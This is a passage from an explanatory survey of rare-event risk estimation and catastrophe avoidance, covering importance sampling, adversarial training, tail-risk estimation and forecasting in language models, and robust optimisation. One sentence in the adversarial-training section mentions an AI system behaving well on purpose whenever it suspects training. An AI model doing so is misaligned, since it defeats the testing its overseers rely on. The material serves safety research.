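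These formulas give sample sizes that are enough for any set of policies, and a particular problem may need fewer. But two policies that differ only in the rare event have identical records until the event appears, and seeing it at least once with 95 per cent probability takes 3 million draws. A learner might still handle an event it has never seen if the event resembles familiar ones. Van Dantzig relied on this kind of extrapolation when he extended a straight line beyond the highest flood on record. A proof based only on counting samples doesn't guarantee that such extrapolation will work.

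### Sampling where the danger is likely to be

A learner that knows the distribution and has some idea which situations are dangerous can practise more on those. The benefit is easy to calculate in a bandit problem, where the learner chooses among K policies. Each time it tries one, it sees a reward between 0 and b and whether a catastrophe follows. A catastrophe carries a penalty of 1/τ, where τ is a very small number that expresses how much risk is tolerable. The learner knows how often each situation will arise in real use, but not which situations make which policies fail. After a trial period, it must settle on a policy whose average reward, after penalties, is within ε of the best.

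A standard bandit method needs a number of trials proportional to

K(b + 1/τ)² ln(1/δ)/ε²

The square of 1/τ appears because payoffs can range from b down to −1/τ, and the number of trials depends on the square of that range.

Suppose the learner also has a guess at where each policy's catastrophes lie. It measures rewards on ordinary situations drawn from the true distribution, and uses importance sampling to measure catastrophes, drawing situations from the guess and correcting for how the guess differs from the true distribution. This works if the guess gives every situation at least 1/a of its true share of the policy's risk, for some known number a, and at least one policy never causes a catastrophe.

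The learner can then cap the penalty from any one draw at a(b + ε). The cap never affects a policy whose expected loss from catastrophes is at most b + ε, because no corrected draw exceeds a times that expected loss. A policy with a higher expected loss is at least ε worse than the safe policy even if it earns the maximum reward, so the learner doesn't need to know how much worse. With the cap in place, the number of trials is proportional to

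K(b + a(b + ε))² ln(1/δ)/ε²

which doesn't depend on τ at all.

The comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because the standard bound does not use the fact that a safe policy exists. If the aim is to find a policy that never causes a catastrophe, the learner can try each policy repeatedly and reject it at the first catastrophe. The number of trials then grows in proportion to 1/τ rather than 1/τ². The table gives rough numbers of trials per policy, ignoring constant factors, with b = 1, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a = 100.

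| Cost of a catastrophe | Standard bound | Rejecting at the first catastrophe | Sampling from the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 30 million | 3.7 million |
| 1 billion | 3 × 10²⁰ | 30 billion | 3.7 million |

The guess saves a factor of only about eight over the better alternative when a catastrophe causes a loss of a million, though the saving grows with the loss.

The assumption about the guess is also very strong. If each situation either causes a catastrophe or doesn't, a = 100 means that at least one in a hundred draws from the guess makes an unsafe policy fail. About 300 draws would then expose an unsafe policy with 95 per cent probability. Most of the difficulty lies in finding a guess that good for every policy. The trials must also be harmless, either because they run in a simulation that the AI system can't escape or because people only review what the policy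 would have done.

The approach extends to a stream of situations chosen by an adversary. At each step the learner either acts for real or runs a harmless trial, guided by an overestimate of how often it needs to check each policy. If the overestimates are too high by at most a constant factor in total, then over T steps both the number of trials and the shortfall in payoff grow no faster than T^(5/6), however large the loss from a catastrophe. Ignoring constants, that means trials on at most 10 per cent of a million steps, or 1 per cent of a trillion.

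### Why importance sampling can make estimates worse

The benefit of importance sampling depends on how much the corrected draws vary. Suppose an event has weight w and the analyst draws it with artificial probability q. Each strike then counts as w/q, and the variance of a single draw is

w²(1 − q)/q

For a one-in-a-million event, drawing with q = ½ cuts the number of draws needed for a typical error of 10 per cent from 100 million to 100.

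With several events, the analyst should ideally draw each one in proportion to its weight. The town's common and rare hazards both have a weight of 100, so each should be drawn half the time. Every corrected draw is then 200, exactly the expected loss, so a single draw is enough. But the analyst has to know the weights to choose those probabilities, and could then add them up to get the expected loss without sampling.

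A poorly chosen sampling scheme can be worse than ordinary sampling. Suppose a one-in-a-million failure can happen in two equally likely ways. The analyst knows about one and draws it half the time, but the scheme makes the other 500 times rarer than it really is. The estimate is still correct on average, but almost every simulation gives half the true probability, with no sign of an error. The standard deviation of each draw is about 16 times that of ordinary sampling. If the scheme never draws the second kind of failure, the estimate is wrong even on average.

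Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, list this need to cover every kind of failure as one of two well-known limits of importance sampling. The other is that the method works by producing many failures during testing, which may be unacceptable if each one does real harm.

### Reinforcement learning with rare events

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards as it moves through a series of states. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, study environments where something rare and damaging sometimes happens whatever the agent does, such as a link failing in a communications network. They assume that the agent knows the true probability of the rare event and trains in a simulator, where it can change only how often the event occurs.

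The agent follows a fixed policy and learns the value of each state, which is the total reward it can expect from there, with later rewards counting for less. The usual method, temporal-difference learning, moves a state's estimate a little towards a target, the latest reward plus the estimate for the next state. Frank and colleagues apply the importance-sampling correction to that target. As their algorithm learns, it also adjusts the artificial probability of rare events to match their share of the state's estimated value. If rare events account for half of the value, the simulator produces them half the time.

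Frank and colleagues prove that if the agent keeps a separate estimate for each state, the estimates converge to the true values with probability one under mild conditions. If there are too many states for that and the agent uses a weighted sum of features instead, they prove that the estimates converge to the same limit as those of ordinary temporal-difference learning. Neither result is about finding a better policy. The second also gives no reason to prefer the new method, since the ordinary one reaches the same limit. The new method's advantage is speed, which they measure only in experiments.

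In the first experiment, a rare event with a probability of 0.001 brought a reward averaging 10,000, while ordinary steps brought about 1. The ordinary method got 2,300 steps for every step the new method took, enough for a 90 per cent chance of seeing the rare event at least once, but the new method was still more accurate. The second experiment simulated a network linking ten North American cities, in which each link failed about once every four years. The algorithm eventually raised each link's failure rate to about once every 54 days. Its estimates converged quickly, while those of the ordinary method were still fluctuating widely after 2,000 simulated decades.

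The later *FIRE* (2022) builds the same correction into Q-learning, which searches for a better policy as well as evaluating a fixed one. It uses this to decide when computing tasks should move between servers that sometimes fail. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) develops sampling schemes for failures that build up over many steps. It combines several schemes so that the simulation doesn't concentrate on one kind of failure and miss the others.

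When a rare failure builds up in steps, estimating the probability of each step takes far fewer samples than simulating the whole sequence. A failure that requires six steps in a row, each with a probability of one in ten, has a probability of one in a million. Estimating that probability to within about 10 per cent takes 100 million complete simulations. If the simulator can start from any step, 5,400 draws for each step give the same accuracy, or about 32,000 in total. Temporal-difference learning also builds long-run estimates from short steps. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* proves that, in environments with finitely many states, one version of the method can estimate very small quantities to within a given percentage far more efficiently than averaging over complete simulations.

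### Searching for every catastrophe

A learner can avoid depending on probabilities altogether if it can search for its own failures. Suppose an agent acts in a series of episodes, and a judge can look at a record of any episode, real or imagined, and decide whether the agent made a catastrophic mistake. The judge is available during training but too slow to consult while the agent is acting. A simple procedure makes any competent learner safe under these conditions. Before each real episode:

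1. Run the agent in every possible environment.
2. If the judge finds a catastrophe, add that record to the training data with a reward of −1, retrain the agent and start again.
3. If there are no catastrophes, go ahead with the real episode.

The procedure provably converges if some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. It finds no more catastrophes than the learner needs to learn such a policy. For example, suppose there are 1,000 possible policies, every situation calls for a choice between two actions, and the agent always takes the action favoured by most of the policies not yet ruled out. Each catastrophe then rules out at least half of the remaining policies, so the procedure finds at most nine catastrophes.

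This argument does not depend on the probability of the catastrophe, so it applies equally to a mistake that would happen once in a trillion episodes and one that would happen every day. But it requires a search that grows exponentially with the number of signals the agent receives. An environment that sends 100 yes-or-no signals has about 10³⁰ possible histories, and checking a billion of them a second would take 40 trillion years. The proof also depends on judging the agent's decisions rather than their outcomes. If the environment can do anything and the judge looks only at outcomes, no policy is safe, because some environments produce a catastrophe whatever the agent does.

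The practical substitute is adversarial training, in which a second system or a team of people looks for inputs that make the agent fail, and the agent trains on what they find. This makes the search feasible but loses the proof, because a failed search doesn't show that no such input exists. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* lists three ways a catastrophe could still happen after this training. Users may stumble on inputs that the testers never considered, or search for them with more resources than the testers had. An AI system might also behave well on purpose whenever it suspects it is in training.

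Finding a failure can be much harder than estimating its probability. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular code, but the codes behave like random numbers, so we can easily estimate the probability of any one of them as about one in 2²⁵⁶.

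### Features that matter only in the tail

Excess loss is the difference in expected loss between the learner's policy and the best available one, so it can be zero even if both fail in the rare event. This can happen when a model has limited capacity. Suppose a model has room for one more feature, meaning a pattern it can detect and use. One candidate lowers the loss by 1 on one input in a million, which lowers the average by 0.000001. Another lowers the loss by 0.001 on one input in a hundred, which lowers the average by ten times as much. The model with the lowest average loss leaves out the feature that helps with the rare input, and more samples would make the learner more likely to leave it out too.

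This is the same cut-off that arises when a fixed budget of effort is divided, with capacity in place of effort. As before, the size of the loss can change the outcome. If the loss from the rare failure were 100 instead of 1, the first feature would lower the average loss by ten times as much as the second and would replace it.

The Alignment Research Center met this problem when it looked for ways to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour without having to find an example. One of its proposals is to describe a network's internal activity with a second model made up of features. If a catastrophe required 20 independent features to be active at once, each with a probability of one in 100, its probability would be 10⁻⁴⁰, far too small to find by sampling. (If the features tended to occur together, it could be as high as one in 100.)

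But the second model also learns by minimising an average, which measures how far its description differs from the network's real activity. A feature for "lethality" might be very useful for estimating the chance of a catastrophe but almost useless for describing ordinary behaviour, so the second model might never learn it. The loss can be calculated without sampling, but the model could still miss the feature even if that calculation included the catastrophic inputs. The researchers wanted a measure that responds more to the tail, and called defining one a major open question.

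*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a way to estimate a network's average output without samples, by following the statistics of its activity from layer to layer. Its theoretical guarantee holds on average over random weights, as the layers become infinitely wide. Training makes a network's weights far from random, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to trained models.

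### Measuring the rare failures of language models

Experiments on trained models test how well the methods estimate probabilities when sampling alone would fail. Wu and Hilton used three small language models with one, two and four layers. The rare event was a model choosing a particular token (a word or part of a word) as its next output after reading random text of a certain kind. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times per kind of text to find the true probabilities, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could then run the model only 65,536 times. With that many runs, ordinary sampling gives an estimate of zero 99.3 per cent of the time for a token with a probability of one in 10 million.

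One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the token more likely. The other fits a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolates into its tail. The better version of this second approach splits each record of activity into two parts and recombines parts from different records as if they were independent, turning 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

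That ranking partly reflects how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Their score was undefined for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested the same models with a score that can handle zeros. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens because none of its sampled inputs produced them. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

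Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that breaks the rare event into stages. It starts with many records of internal activity, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each stage. When overestimates and underestimates were weighted about equally in the score, this method did better than recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer one. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, recombination scored better because it tended to overestimate. The staged method relies on a simplified distribution of the model's activity, which led to some severe underestimates.

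Single tokens are very different from the failures that people worry about. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated the chance that a model would answer a given request harmfully, using 313 harmful requests and five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, it answered 1.6 per cent of them harmfully. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, it answered 74 per cent of them harmfully at least once.

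To estimate such probabilities with fewer answers, Angell and colleagues changed each model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled from the altered model and corrected for the difference. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 ordinary answers would have a 95 per cent chance of including no harmful ones. The catastrophes in most of the earlier examples are much rarer than one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also found that harmlessly rewording a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to another.

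For rarer failures, creating a suitable altered model is itself a rare-event problem. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if a failure has probability μ, a learner sees only one example in every 1/μ ordinary runs, so it has very little to learn from. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the altered model by sampling only from the original. Their method pauses partway through the answers, uses the model's internal activity to judge which ones seem to be heading towards the failure, and gives those more of the remaining budget. It was more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling on both small and large models.

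### Forecasting failures that have not yet happened

A developer may test a model on a thousand requests before releasing it to answer billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use near-failures in the small test to predict the worst failures after release. Even if no test request produces a harmful answer, each has some probability of doing so, and the highest of these probabilities tends to rise in a regular way as the number of requests grows.

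The method assumes that −log₁₀ p, where p is the riskiest request's probability of producing a harmful answer, shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose p is one in 100 million for the riskiest of 100 requests and one in 10,000 for the riskiest of 1,000. Then −log₁₀ p has halved from 8 to 4, so the method forecasts a p of one in 100 for 10,000 requests and one in ten for 100,000. In practice, the method fits this relationship to the ten riskiest test requests.

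Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000. In their tests on dangerous chemical and biological information, 86 per cent of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sample sizes in those tests, the figure was 72 per cent. Their forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method based on a bell curve. They tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many requests as in the evaluation, and assumed the later requests would be of the same kind.

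Schwarzer and Niekum explain that these forecasts usually err on the safe side because, for typical tails and sample sizes, fitting a line to the few highest scores gives a forecast that is too high on average. But if a rare kind of failure is missing from the test set, the line describes only the ordinary failures, and the forecast can be far too low. In one of their experiments, an agent had to cross a small grid, and about 0.15 per cent of the grids were full of traps. A test set of 100 grids would include none of these 86 per cent of the time, while a later set of 2,000 would include at least one 95 per cent of the time.

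The remedy is to train the model so that its failures become easier to predict. The method repeatedly splits a pool of tasks into a small set and a large one, forecasts the worst failures in the large set from the small one, and adjusts the model to reduce the forecast error. To stop the model from becoming predictable by failing more often, the method blocks any change that would raise the risk on a task.

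One test of the method used a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters, which had to keep a password secret. The method reduced the squared error in forecasting the worst leak about 60-fold, while training the model directly against leaks reduced it less than 20-fold. Both made the worst leaks equally unlikely, but the new method changed the model's ordinary behaviour over 100 times less. On the grids, the error fell 14-fold, or 52-fold with a simple correction afterwards, and the worst failures became about 3.5 times less severe. The large training sets almost always contained the rare kind of failure. The method can therefore make a known kind of failure predictable when it is missing from a test set, but a developer still has to find examples of it for training.

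### When a mistake ends the learning

Most of these methods let the learner fail in a simulation or a test. A learner that must learn in the real world may not survive its first catastrophe, and the usual guarantee does not rule one out. Many proofs about learning over time show that the average excess loss per round goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. Suppose the average chance of catastrophe per round, over T rounds, is 1/√T, which goes to zero as T grows. Over a million rounds, that average is still one in 1,000, so the learner has almost no chance of surviving them all. As *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains, the total chance of catastrophe has to go to zero, not just the average.

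Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give the learner a mentor it can ask what to do. Each round's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the learner tries to maximise the product of these chances. They prove that, in general, any learner either keeps asking for help at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

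The outlook is better if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that could be learned if mistakes were harmless. For such classes, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that gets closer and closer to the mentor's success at avoiding catastrophe, while asking for help in a smaller and smaller share of rounds. As the 2025 follow-up explains, the learner acts on its own in situations close to ones it has already asked about and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. It therefore doesn't need to experience a catastrophe, or know its probability, to avoid it. But it can expect to do only about as well as the mentor, so a rare catastrophe that the mentor would not have avoided remains a danger.

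## What happens when the assumed probabilities are wrong

An optimiser with the wrong probabilities divides effort by the same rules but allocates the wrong amounts. The extra expected loss depends on the size and direction of the error, and on how effort reduces the loss.

### The cost of a wrong probability

Suppose a hazard would cause a loss L, each unit of effort costs λ, and r units leave a fraction exp(−r) of the expected loss. An optimiser that believes the probability is p spends ln(pL/λ) units. If the true probability is q, the expected loss that remains is λq/p, so the total cost is

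λq/p + λ ln(pL/λ)

An optimiser that believed q would have paid λ + λ ln(qL/λ). Subtracting this gives the waste:

λ(q/p − 1 − ln(q/p))

| Size of the error | Waste from underestimating | Waste from overestimating |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 0.31λ | 0.19λ |
| Factor of 10 | 6.7λ | 1.4λ |
| Factor of 100 | 94.4λ | 3.6λ |
| Factor of 1,000 | 992λ | 5.9λ |

Underestimating the probability of a catastrophe leaves an expected loss that grows in proportion to the error. Overestimating it leads to too much protection, but each further tenfold overestimate adds only 2.3 units of effort. Small errors in either direction hardly matter, since a 10 per cent error wastes about 0.005λ.

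This formula applies to the Dutch dikes, with λ equal to 13 million guilders, the cost of raising the dike by 33 cm. If floods in South Holland were 100 times more likely than the Delta Committee believed, the dike height it calculated as best would make the total expected cost about 1.25 billion guilders higher than the minimum. The excess would be 48 million guilders if floods were 100 times less likely than it believed.

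The waste depends on the ratio q/p, so a hundredfold underestimate causes as much waste for a rare hazard as for a common one, provided both get some effort. The probabilities of rare events are usually harder to estimate, so much of the waste is likely to come from rare events. A mistake in L has the same effect as a mistake in p.

The asymmetry comes from the exponential curve. If r units of effort leave an expected loss of qL/r instead, the waste is

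√(λqL) × (√(q/p) + √(p/q) − 2)

which is the same for an overestimate as for an underestimate. A hundredfold error in either direction then wastes about four times what the best plan costs in total.

Someone who is unsure of the probability can still minimise expected loss by using the average of the possible values. Suppose the true probability is equally likely to be one in 10,000 or one in a million. The average is about one in 20,000. Under the exponential curve, an optimiser that uses this figure wastes 1.6λ on average, while one that uses the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, one in 100,000, wastes 4.1λ. Averaging already favours caution, but it requires someone to say how likely each value is.

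### Events that get no effort

The formula assumes that the optimiser spends something on the hazard. If pL is λ or less, it spends nothing, and the waste is

qL − λ − λ ln(qL/λ)

for any q above the cut-off λ/L. This figure is the same whether the optimiser thinks the event slightly too unlikely to be worth any effort or gives it a probability of zero.

With λ = 0.1, giving the town's rare hazard a probability of zero wastes 99.2 a year out of a weight of 100. The opposite mistake, preparing for that hazard when it does not exist, wastes only 0.69. This imbalance grows with L. Omitting an event, as the early dike calculations did with soil failures, can therefore be far worse than misjudging the probability of one that is included.

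### Averaging over the worst cases

Some objectives guard against large losses directly. One of them, conditional value at risk, is the average of the worst fraction α of losses. With α = 1 per cent, the town would look at the worst 1 per cent of years and minimise the average loss in them. With α = 100 per cent it would be minimising expected loss, and as α approaches zero only the worst possible loss counts. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed that the measure equals the smallest value, over all numbers c, of

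c + (average of the loss in excess of c)/α

where a loss below c has an excess of zero. This makes it practical to optimise, because a computer can search for the best plan and the best c together. With a finite list of scenarios, and losses that depend linearly on the plan, the problem becomes a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The original paper assumed that losses vary continuously. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the method to distributions with separate lumps of probability, like the town's.

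Conditional value at risk is also the highest possible expected loss when no event's true probability is more than 1/α times its assumed probability. The expected loss is highest when the worst events are as likely as this limit allows. Starting with the worst event, each probability is multiplied by 1/α until the new probabilities add up to 1, and all remaining events get probability zero. The total reaches 1 when the events included had an assumed probability of α in total, though the last event may get only part of its allowed increase. The resulting expected loss is therefore the average loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes under the assumed probabilities.

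Conditional value at risk at α = 1 per cent is the average loss in the worst 1 per cent of cases, so it multiplies the probability of each event in that tail by 100. A one-in-a-million event there counts as one in 10,000. Someone may minimise this measure because they dislike large losses or because they distrust the probabilities, and their choices look the same either way. If the distribution is known, only the dislike of large losses is a reason to use it. The measure gives no protection against an event that the analyst has left out, because an event given zero probability still has zero probability after multiplying by 100.

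### Choosing a set of possible distributions

In distributionally robust optimisation, the planner chooses a set of probability distributions that might be true, finds each plan's highest expected loss across that set, and picks the plan for which it is lowest. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 asked how much stock a seller should order if they know only the mean and variance of demand.

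The mean and variance only loosely constrain the probability of rare events. A distribution with a given mean and variance can have up to a 1 per cent probability of landing at least ten standard deviations from the mean, compared with about 1.5 in 10²³ for a bell curve. Later methods therefore consider only distributions close to a best estimate. If the estimate improves as data arrive and the planner shrinks the set of distributions accordingly, the method eventually becomes minimising expected loss.

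How far the probability of a rare event can rise depends on how closeness is measured. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of the new probabilities to the old, weighted by the new ones. If it is limited to 0.001, a probability of one in a million can rise about 226-fold, but a probability of 0.1 can rise only to 0.114. A probability of zero has to stay at zero. Under a limit on total variation, the largest change in the probability of any set of outcomes, an event's probability can rise from zero, as long as the planner has listed the event as possible and given it a loss.

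Minimax is the extreme case, in which the set contains every distribution. The adversary then puts all the probability on the worst outcome, so the original probabilities no longer matter. In van Dantzig's model, a planner using minimax would build nothing, because the sea could overtop a dike of any height.

Psychology is a weak argument for worst-case planning against rare catastrophes. Kuhn and colleagues cite evidence that many people prefer known risks to unknown ones, which would support such planning, but *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reports that experiments on losses and on unlikely events have tended to find the opposite preference.

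### Five rules for one town

The differences are easiest to see with the town's common hazard (probability 0.1, loss 1,000) and its rare one (probability one in a million, loss 100 million). The town has 10 units of effort, and r units spent on a hazard multiply its damage by exp(−r) without changing its probability. The town could use any of these rules:

- Minimise expected loss.
- Minimise conditional value at risk at α = 1 per cent.
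- Minimise the worst expected loss when up to 0.0001 of probability may move from any outcomes to any others (distributionally robust optimisation with total variation).
- Find the lowest level that the loss has at most a 1 per cent chance of exceeding (a limit on the probability of failure).
- Minimise the worst possible loss (minimax).

| Rule | Effort on common and rare hazards | Loss if common hazard strikes | Loss if rare hazard strikes | Average loss per year | Average if rare hazard is 100 times likelier |
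|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 5.00 and 5.00 | 6.7 | 674,000 | 1.35 | 68 |
| Conditional value at risk | 3.85 and 6.15 | 21 | 213,000 | 2.34 | 23 |
| Distributionally robust | 2.69 and 7.31 | 68 | 67,000 | 6.84 | 13.5 |
| Failure-probability limit | 10 and 0 | 0.05 | 100 million | 100 | 10,000 |
| Minimax | 0 and 10 | 1,000 | 4,500 | 100 | 100 |

Conditional value at risk multiplies the rare hazard's probability by 100, but it also raises the common hazard's from 0.1 to almost 1. The rare hazard's probability rises only about tenfold relative to the common one's, so the plan shifts just 1.15 units of effort. At α = 10 per cent, almost every strike of either hazard is in the worst tail, and the plan is the same as for expected loss. A town that chose α = 0.01 per cent would have an average loss of 21. The protection this measure gives depends on both α and how common the other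 hazards are.

The robust plan treats the rare hazard as having a probability of 0.000101. This is almost exactly the best plan if the hazard is 100 times likelier than the town believed, but if the original estimate was right, its average loss is five times the lowest possible. It does better on average than minimising expected loss only if the chance of a hundredfold underestimate is above about 9 per cent. For conditional value at risk, the figure is about 2 per cent. A town that could estimate that chance would do better still by averaging the probabilities and minimising expected loss.

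Minimax and the failure limit lead the town into opposite mistakes. Under minimax, it spends everything on the rare hazard and loses 1,000 about once a decade. Under the failure limit, it spends everything on the common hazard, because the rare one falls within the 1 per cent of years the rule lets it ignore. The average losses are almost identical because the two hazards have equal weights. Any limit from one in a million to just under one in ten gives the same plan, but a limit even slightly below one in a million turns the rule into minimax.

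If effort reduced only the probabilities, minimax would give no guidance, because the worst loss would be 100 million under every plan that left the rare hazard possible.

*Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Rockafellar, 2007) objects that a failure limit ignores whether exceeding it brings "merely inconvenience or a disaster". Whether the limit is met also depends on how an analyst groups the hazards. Two independent hazards that each have a 0.6 per cent chance of causing a failure meet a 1 per cent limit separately, but together they have about a 1.2 per cent chance and exceed it. Allowing for errors in the probabilities need not help. Kuhn and colleagues report that a robust failure limit, which must hold for every probability distribution in a set, is the same as an ordinary limit at a different level for a wide class of such sets. The town would still neglect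 the rare hazard unless that level fell below one in a million.

*Buffered environmental contours* (2019) describes a stricter version of the failure probability used in structural design, called the buffered failure probability. This is the fraction of outcomes, counted from the worst, whose average loss equals the failure level. Suppose the town counts any loss above 100 as a failure. Under the expected-loss plan, the ordinary failure probability is one in a million, but the buffered one is 0.72 per cent, because the rare hazard would cause a loss far above 100.

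### Should governments pay extra to avoid catastrophes?

When the losses are deaths, several of these rules would have a government accept more deaths on average in return for fewer large disasters. Rheinberger and Treich call a planner catastrophe-averse if the planner prefers the plan whose death toll varies less when the expected number of deaths is the same. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis is neutral, because it multiplies the expected number of deaths by a fixed value per life.

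The *Reactor Safety Study* assumed that society dislikes one large accident more than many small ones. Surveys mostly suggest otherwise. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich tabulate, 13 show people accepting the riskier spread of deaths, three show aversion to it and three are mixed. In a study of the London Underground, 20 per cent of respondents thought 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67 per cent thought the separate accidents worse. The surveys posed hypothetical choices, usually with fewer than 1,000 lives at stake, so they are poor evidence about disasters that could destroy a country.

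People's mistakes about probability don't account for the pattern either. *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes* (Heidari, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) uses the tendency to overweight small probabilities to explain policies that expected harm cannot explain. But as Rheinberger and Treich observe, that tendency should make people more averse to catastrophes, so something else probably outweighs it.

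Fairness may be part of the explanation. In one experiment, 53 participants chose how to distribute serum among 100 islanders facing a fatal disease, when there was not enough to protect them all fully. Sharing it equally would leave everyone with a 10 per cent risk of death. Giving it all to one half would leave that half with a 5 per cent risk and the others with 15 per cent. Both options have ten expected deaths, but the death toll varies slightly less under the unequal one, so a catastrophe-averse planner would choose it. All but one of the participants chose to share equally.

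The strongest objection to catastrophe aversion is that it can lead to more deaths. Several European countries limit how often accidents may kill a given number of people or more, and some of these limits fall faster than the number of deaths rises. Suppose a regulator allows accidents with at least d deaths no more often than 0.1/d² times a year. A plant that has a 9 per cent chance each year of killing one person passes. A plant whose only possible accident would kill 100 people, with a probability of one in 50,000 a year, fails because the limit for 100 deaths is one in 100,000. Yet the first plant kills 45 times as many people on average. Such a rule works like minimax, because whether a plant passes depends only on the point where its accident frequency is highest relative to the limit, not on its total expected deaths.

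The case for aversion is stronger when a disaster does harm beyond the individual deaths. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares a certainty of 200 deaths with a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million, about two-thirds of the US population when he wrote. The expected deaths are equal, but he argues that losing most of a country is much more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. Rheinberger and Treich note that an extreme event may destroy the courts and insurers that a society needs to recover. On a smaller scale, the American president and vice-president travel separately because losing both at once would do more harm than losing each at a different time.

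An optimiser can count that harm by using a larger L. The judge Richard Posner did something similar when he valued each life lost in human extinction at $28 million, to reflect the horror of the event, while the US Environmental Protection Agency was using about $8 million for an ordinary statistical life. This reasoning supports giving extra weight to disasters that a society could not recover from, but it gives much less support to an extra penalty for every accident that kills 50 people instead of one.
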